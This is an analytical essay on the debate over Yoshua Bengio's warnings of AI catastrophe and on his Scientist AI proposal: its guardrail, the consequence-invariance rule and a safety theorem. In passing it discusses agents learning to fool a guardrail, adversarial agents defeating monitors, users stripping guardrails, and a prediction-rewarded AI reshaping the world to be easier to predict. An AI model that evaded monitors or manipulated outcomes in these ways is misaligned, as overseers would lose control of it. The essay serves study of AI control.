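It is hard to establish whether the warnings attract investment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings were spreading. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives have usually played down the dangers of what they sell. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he is not neutral in this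 dispute, but the point about ChatGPT is sound.

The claim of exaggeration depends on what the systems can do, and METR's results on long software tasks show that the Magic 8 Ball comparison is now a poor one. In 2024, Bengio agreed that machines don't think as people do, but he called this "a distraction" in a discussion of catastrophe, because what matters is which problems they can solve. Bender has since argued, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. That is a good reason to ask which system a warning is about, but it does less to weaken Bengio's argument, which is about particular abilities, such as planning and doing AI research, whatever the systems are called.

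### Who built the bridge

Gebru objects that stories of models "going rogue" make a company's failure sound like a machine's decision. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked WIRED in September 2026, in a passage that Moskovitz (2026) posted on Mastodon. She said that after a collapse people ask who built the bridge so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient, and that builders need permits. Bender has campaigned against such language. In June 2026, she and Nanna Inie published advice in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 on how to discuss AI without making it sound human.

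Like Gebru, Bengio wants to hold AI developers responsible, and he has used the same comparison. In an autumn 2023 interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he said that AI developers should have to follow safety protocols, as bridge builders do, even though this would cost more. In 2026 he told Wiblin that governments could use liability to make companies invest in safety.

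Bengio and Gebru differ over what an investigator should look at. Bengio wrote in 2024 that engineers do not directly design an AI's behaviour, "only how it learns", so he wants to know what goals the training produced. Gebru fears that this question excuses the company. It doesn't have to, just as finding flawed steel in a fallen bridge doesn't excuse whoever chose the steel. But a company's lawyers would surely prefer a headline about a rogue model to one about a negligent firm, and Bengio's way of talking makes the headline about the model easier to write. It is still unclear how much describing AI in human terms changes whom people blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, warns that organisations may use such language to obscure human decisions, but finds that its specific role in distracting people from present harms needs more study.

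### Bengio's reply

In his 2024 essay, Bengio reports that he has "been asked to stop talking" about catastrophic risks, on the grounds that the subject would "suck all the air out of the room" and leave no attention for established harms to human rights. He does not say who asked.

1. A democracy discusses many things at once. People rarely tell campaigners to keep quiet about climate change in case they harm the discussion of child labour.
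2. Long-term and short-term policies on the same problem can go together. Countries try both to limit climate change and to adapt to the change already under way.
3. Catastrophe may not be far off. Bengio says he would understand the request if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. But there are plausible ways for it to happen, the stakes are very high, and people inside the leading laboratories say that AGI could be a few years away. Laws and treaties could take longer than that.
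4. Both camps want government to protect the public, and both face the same lobby, so they lose by fighting each other.

The first step of Bengio's reply answers a demand to stop talking about extinction, which he says he received. It is weaker against the published critics, who worry about priorities, because a parliamentary committee has limited time even if a country can discuss many issues at once.

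The climate comparison is better, but it also has a limit. Cutting emissions now reduces how much people will have to adapt later, whereas preventing an AI takeover does nothing for a man arrested because of a faulty face match. Some rules, such as independent testing before release, could address both present harms and extinction risk, but others can't. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly side with Bengio here, give the example of removing bias and toxicity from training data, which may do little to reduce existential risk.

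The argument depends mostly on its third step. If catastrophe is plausible and may be near, it deserves some of the committee's time even if other subjects get less. That justifies a trade-off but doesn't show that there isn't one.

Bengio's appeal for unity is sensible, since the Stochastic Parrots statement and his own essay both ask for public oversight. But he had made the appeal harder to accept by telling Lovely the previous autumn that the distraction charge was "not an honest argument." In the same answer, he called the division between the camps sad. The critics he hoped to win over had given reasons for the charge, and he had no evidence that they were insincere.

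Bengio's record supports him better than that remark does. He told Lovely that he had spent eight years working with social scientists and philosophers on the ethics and social effects of AI, and that present and future worries were both about human rights. According to the essay, the International AI Safety Report covers current human rights issues as well as threats to privacy, democracy and copyright. This makes it hard to accuse him of ignoring present harms, although a list of topics doesn't show how much weight each one gets. He also has to choose what to work on himself, and his critics would choose differently. When Wiblin asked which experiments might convince sceptics, Bengio said that this research was important but that his energy was going into Scientist AI.

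### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best direct evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

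Participants in the main treatment groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

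The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
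| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, participants who read them should have rated those harms lower. The only rating that fell was in the May experiment, where participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one as large as May's. Participants considered immediate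 harms more likely than existential ones throughout, whichever headlines they had read.

The first two rows slightly support the claim about advertising, since reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. The effect was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and it was not significant on a ten-point scale in June. The experiments did not test whether anyone became more eager to buy or invest.

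They are also a limited test of distraction. Participants read five headlines once, while the critics are complaining about years of coverage. And someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers at eight out of ten, because a high rating for one doesn't require a lower rating for the other. Hoes's summary for the University of Zurich is more careful than the paper's title. She said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

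### Laws and budgets

Extinction talk might displace more than public concern, and the critics care at least as much about what officials and funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. The review treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions even after the Zurich experiments.

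Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of such distraction and found few. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Citing a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, they add that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving funding and that public interest in the subject, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew. They concede that Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, but consider this natural for an international meeting.

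These examples are enough to reject the claim that talk of extinction has driven present harms off the agenda, but they are weaker evidence that it has drawn no time or money away from them. The legislature spent time debating and passing the catastrophic-risk bill before Newsom vetoed it. Continued funding for AI ethics doesn't show how much the field would have received without a rival cause. The examples all date from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show where legislators have spent their time since. A proper test would count hearings, bills and grants by subject over several years, and would also have to estimate what officials would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

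### Bengio's own worry about distraction

In 2026 Bengio himself expressed a version of the critics' fear. Wiblin asked him how to get governments to treat loss of control as a top concern. Bengio replied that the only way to catch people's attention in a short message is to talk about what already preoccupies them, such as jobs and AI's effect on children. But he added that this may produce regulation that deals with those worries and "doesn't deal with more serious problems".

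He is probably right about what catches attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern about AI more than those about extinction. Together with the Zurich results, this suggests that Bengio's subject, extinction, is at a disadvantage in competing for public concern.

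His remark is consistent with the first step of his 2024 reply, because a country can discuss children and loss of control in the same year and still legislate only on children. But it is hard to reconcile with the last step. If rules against present harms may leave the gravest risks untouched, the two camps' interests converge less than he had claimed, and they may need different laws even if both want regulation. Critics can make the reverse point, since a law that makes companies test their largest models for dangerous capabilities may do nothing about a small program that rejects tenants or underpays drivers. In an alliance, the two camps would therefore have to bargain over what goes into each bill, which Bengio's appeal for unity doesn't address.

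## The doubt that Scientist AI can compete with AI agents

People who share Bengio's fears can still doubt his proposed remedy, Scientist AI. Companies build agents because customers want work done, so a safer system that did less work would do little to change the race among companies. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin described a longstanding worry of this kind about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, and put several versions of it to him. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) answer other versions without naming anyone who holds them.

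### From text to probabilities

Today's language models first learn to predict the next word of human text, and reinforcement learning then pushes them towards responses that people like. Bengio would keep the same kinds of neural network and nearly the same text, but change how engineers present the text and what the training rewards.

1. Tagging. Software sorts every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. "The Earth orbits the Sun" takes the factual form, while a claim by the Flat Earth Society enters the data only as something the society wrote.
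2. Explanation. The model infers the hidden facts that would best account for the records. Whenever a source claims something, the truth of that claim must be among the candidate explanations, with a probability attached. If many people say the Earth is flat, a shared false belief explains their words better than a flat Earth does, because it fits the rest of the data.
3. Prediction. Given a statement in the factual form, the central network, called the Predictor, outputs the probability that it is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior: the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad set of theories, favouring the simpler ones, and updating on all the data.
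4. Guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm with the answer released and with it withheld. If release adds too much risk, the user gets no answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts success at 55% and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30%, so the system withholds it. The same check can cover actions that another AI proposes.

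The tags let users ask about the world, whereas an ordinary model, Bengio says, can only answer as some person would. But the certified facts come mostly from mathematics, software and science, and people also want answers about politics and psychology. Wiblin could imagine the method failing on those subjects. Bengio replied that it would fail by giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is the honest response to ignorance. That reply is more reassuring about safety than about competitiveness, since few customers will pay for a system that is usually unsure.

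### Why training ignores consequences

Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions, a rule Bengio calls consequence invariance. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. A powerful AI rewarded for future accuracy would have a similar incentive to make the world simpler. Bengio's extreme example is a world without people, which would be much easier to predict.

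The Predictor therefore trains only on a fixed set of past data. Engineers may not reward it for what happens after its release, or use those results to choose between versions of it. They may add the results to the data for a later training run, as more events to explain. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers without having a goal of causing them.

Scientist AI excludes reinforcement learning aimed at results in the world, which Bengio called "evil" on a slide. Companies rely on that kind of training to make their agents capable, which raises doubt that Scientist AI can compete commercially.

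### From adviser to agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a February 2025 paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposed a non-agentic system that would explain the world without acting in it. The system would help scientists and serve as a guardrail on other people's agents. LawZero's overview *The Scientist AI* divides agency into affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence. The plan was to limit affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

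By April 2026, Bengio was describing an agent as the next step after the guardrail. An honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve a user's goal and meet a safety goal, and software can then use those estimates to choose actions. The same network would propose the actions and judge how harmful they are. Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety could be reused for the agent.

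The theory paper, which followed in July, leaves the design of such an agent outside its scope, so the version with the best chance of competing has the least published theory behind it.

How much a guardrail reduces an agent's performance depends on how the agent chooses among the actions the guardrail permits. For example, a company might ask an agent to repair a security flaw on a server, with a guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm (an invented figure).

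| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the live server at once | 90% | 6% | No |
| Repair and test a copy, then switch over | 80% | 0.8% | Yes |
| Write instructions for an engineer | 60% | 0.1% | Yes |

An agent that always takes the safest permitted action writes the instructions. Its chance of success is 20 percentage points lower than if it tested a copy, and 30 points lower than that of an agent with no guardrail. An agent that takes the most promising permitted action tests a copy, which lowers the chance by only 10 points compared with no guardrail. Uncertainty can increase the loss. If the Predictor estimated that the true risk of testing a copy could be as high as 3%, a cautious guardrail would block that action too.

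Small losses add up over a long job. If a job has ten such steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps are independent, the agent without a guardrail finishes 35% of the time. The agent that tests copies finishes 11% of the time, and the one that writes instructions less than 1%. But the first agent does harm at least once in 46% of jobs, compared with 8% for the second and 1% for the third.

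Another problem is that every step leading to the 8% passed a 1% limit. Bengio and colleagues recognise that steps acceptable on their own can be unacceptable together, and they leave it to each system's designers to relate the limit on a single step to the limit on the whole sequence.

### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theorem concerns the Predictor alone. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm above a limit the designers have chosen, compared with a system that never answers. The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers stray from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that fraction within a band. Then:

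probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is short. If the dangerous fraction is at most C × R in every band, it is at most C × R overall. The hard part is showing that C × R is small. With R at one in a billion and C at a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which gives no protection.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10 to the power of 20,000 would make them all. That figure depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. But a predictor that generally underrated slow psychological harm could make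 thousands of these mistakes because of that one misconception. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper concedes that harmful predictors can be far less rare if training barely penalises the kind of errors that cause harm.

The argument about C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

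Bengio gave Wiblin a simpler intuition, that the system is about as unlikely to pursue a difficult, harmful goal as a network with random settings. "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" he asked. Such a network can do little harm, but it is also useless. The theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare among accurate networks as well as random ones, and the paper gives a plausible argument for this but doesn't prove it for any specific threat.

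The wider safety case also assumes that the tagging is sound, that no one selected the data to steer the results, and that the Predictor's starting assumptions are neutral. It further assumes that a guardrail using ideal probabilities would keep the total risk within the limit.

Bengio acknowledges that the guarantee requires training a model from scratch and is lost if developers instead fine-tune an existing one (train it further on new data). LawZero excludes misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agents built on the Predictor from the guarantee. The network may also hold beliefs that it cannot express in language. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepted that the system might withhold knowledge but held that it would not lie.

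*AI Safety* (2026), a paper on assuring the safety of whole AI systems, treats Scientist AI as one useful component and proposes adding independent verification and operational controls around it. That seems right, because Scientist AI's guarantee has so many exclusions.

### Learning without acting

Wiblin's first doubt about competence was that an oracle can't run experiments, which are often the best way to find out how something works. He also recalled that models from a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page. Companies had to give them a lot of extra training before they could do useful things.

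Bengio distinguishes between making the best prediction from existing data and deciding what to find out next. A good probabilistic predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty, so an agent built on it could choose informative experiments that the guardrail permits. The Predictor can learn practical skills from records of what any agent did, including which buttons it clicked, and what happened next. Bengio also expects a model that learns causes to work better in unfamiliar situations, because the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change.

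This is a good answer to the claim that a system that does not act cannot learn about causes, since it can learn from other people's experiments. It is less convincing about skill, because an agent in reinforcement learning can attempt a task thousands of times and learn from its own errors. The Predictor can use recent results as background to a question, but its lasting knowledge changes only when engineers retrain it. Records of other agents may not contain the mistakes the Predictor would make. Bengio hopes to borrow the industry's research on continual learning, which aims to let models absorb new information as they work, but he could use only the methods that respect consequence invariance.

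### Advice against action

A company whose AI recommends a trade and waits for approval may lose to one whose AI trades without waiting. In war, the delay could get people killed. If Scientist AI can only give advice, this objection is close to decisive wherever speed matters.

The paper replies that the Predictor can stay passive while the system around it acts. Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, would search databases, run tools and carry out decisions under explicit rules. A person would not have to approve every step, but the guardrail would still require extra computation and forbid some actions.

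A deeper difficulty in war is that the guardrail compares acting with doing nothing, and the paper assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. It says that situations where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis. An air-defence system that declines to fire is in that situation. Armies also intend some of the harm they do, so a military user would define "harm" to exclude harm to the enemy, and the guarantee does not cover whether that definition is wise.

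Bengio doesn't expect technology alone to end such races. He told 80,000 Hours that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear giving rivals an advantage, and that a demonstrably safe way to build competent AI would make regulation much easier. On this view, Scientist AI only has to be good enough that governments would be willing to require it, not better than every reckless competitor. This approach still depends on an international agreement that he has not yet secured.

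### Turning a predictor into an agent

Wiblin recalled that some critics had the opposite worry. They thought a good oracle would effectively be an agent, because anyone who had one could ask it which action would best achieve a goal and then take that action.

Bengio agrees that a predictor can easily be turned into an agent, and now intends to do this himself. The ease of conversion helps his commercial case, because it means the system can do more than give advice. But it weakens the idea that a non-agentic system is safe to distribute. He concedes that someone could remove the guardrail, or tell the AI to "fend for yourself".

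He also sees a danger in training an agent separately from its guardrail. A clever agent could learn which proposals the guardrail wrongly accepts, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. He proposes training both together in one network and keeping the agent away from cases where the guardrail is unsure. He calls the fully adversarial case, in which someone else builds an agent to defeat the guardrail, "hopeless".

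That creates a problem for LawZero's first product, which will monitor agents that other companies have trained. Those companies may not be trying to defeat it, but LawZero won't control how their agents learn. Bengio also says that a smarter agent can outwit a small monitor, and that his own guardrail can use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. But many of today's small monitors also specialise in harm. His could still do better if its estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable, and Wiblin makes the fair point that a monitor built on different principles is less likely to side with an agent than a copy of that agent is.

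### Why companies have not adopted it

Bengio thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because it would have to reason in steps that the system can check against one another. Wiblin was sceptical, saying that if this were true, the companies would be putting more money and people into the approach.

Bengio answered that they did not really understand the idea, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that the leading companies have the money to try a different approach but are too busy competing to give it much attention. Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might gamble on one, and Bengio found that plausible.

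The first part of his answer has grown less convincing since the paper came out in July. The second is believable, but it would explain equally well why companies ignored a bad idea. Their indifference is weak evidence either way while nobody has a working model to show them.

### Money and time

According to The Logic, LawZero began with a reported US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. In spring 2026, Bengio put total philanthropic funding at about US$35 million. In July, Jensen Huang's Nvidia donated computing resources (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

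Wiblin roughly estimated that LawZero's rivals have $100 billion. C$300 million is less than 0.3% of that. Bengio called hundreds of millions "peanuts" compared with the companies' resources, but enough for a proof of concept. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions, which he hopes companies, governments or philanthropists will provide once they have seen the evidence.

Bengio does not expect training Scientist AI to cost much more than training an ordinary model of the same size. But using it to monitor an agent requires training a second model. Wiblin estimated that this would double the computing cost if the monitor were as capable as the agent, and Bengio said that was roughly right. He added that companies using a full-sized language model as a monitor already spend a similar amount on one they can't fully trust.

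LawZero may be shorter of time than of money. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. The length of task that agents can handle has been doubling in a matter of months by METR's measure, so the guardrail may have to monitor agents much more capable than today's. Bengio's answer is to work in stages. An early guardrail that doesn't meet all the theorem's conditions could still reduce the risk and allow more time to develop the agent.

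Wiblin also described why most technical safety researchers work on patching current systems. If patches could cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would achieve four times as much as a perfect design that removed the last 10%. Bengio replied that both efforts can go on at once and that his project costs a fraction of what companies spend. His reply justifies funding LawZero but doesn't settle which effort a particular researcher should join. The argument for LawZero is strongest if patches will stop working as AI gets smarter, which Bengio suspects but doesn't claim to know.

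### The missing comparison

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained Scientist AI and no test of whether one could match existing models. It did list an experiment on whether ordinary language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, which is relevant to safety but not to whether a Scientist AI can compete.

The theory paper argues that a good Predictor would keep all of a language model's ability to predict text. Given any opening words, engineers could ask it for the probability that the next word is "cat", then "dog", and so on, until they had the same next-word probabilities that a language model provides. The design can therefore represent the same knowledge, but this doesn't establish that training will find that knowledge as efficiently, and the paper states that it includes no test of whether current methods do.

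Bengio told Wiblin about two kinds of comparison. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare the honesty and capability of each with those of an open model of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would use the Scientist AI method to fine-tune a larger existing model, preferably one that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. It would then track whether the model becomes less deceptive as fine-tuning continues, and whether it remains as capable.

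LawZero has run into a problem with the second kind. Most of the open models it tried did worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their makers had trained them too closely to those tests. Fine-tuning might therefore lower a model's score without making it less capable. One remedy would be to fine-tune a second copy on ordinary text for just as long and compare the two.

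Good results would only partly answer whether Scientist AI can compete commercially. Even if a small model matches its twin at answering questions, the approach may not keep up at a scale thousands of times more expensive. Critics expect a Scientist AI agent to do worse than a leading commercial agent on a long task, and neither comparison, as Bengio described them, tests this.
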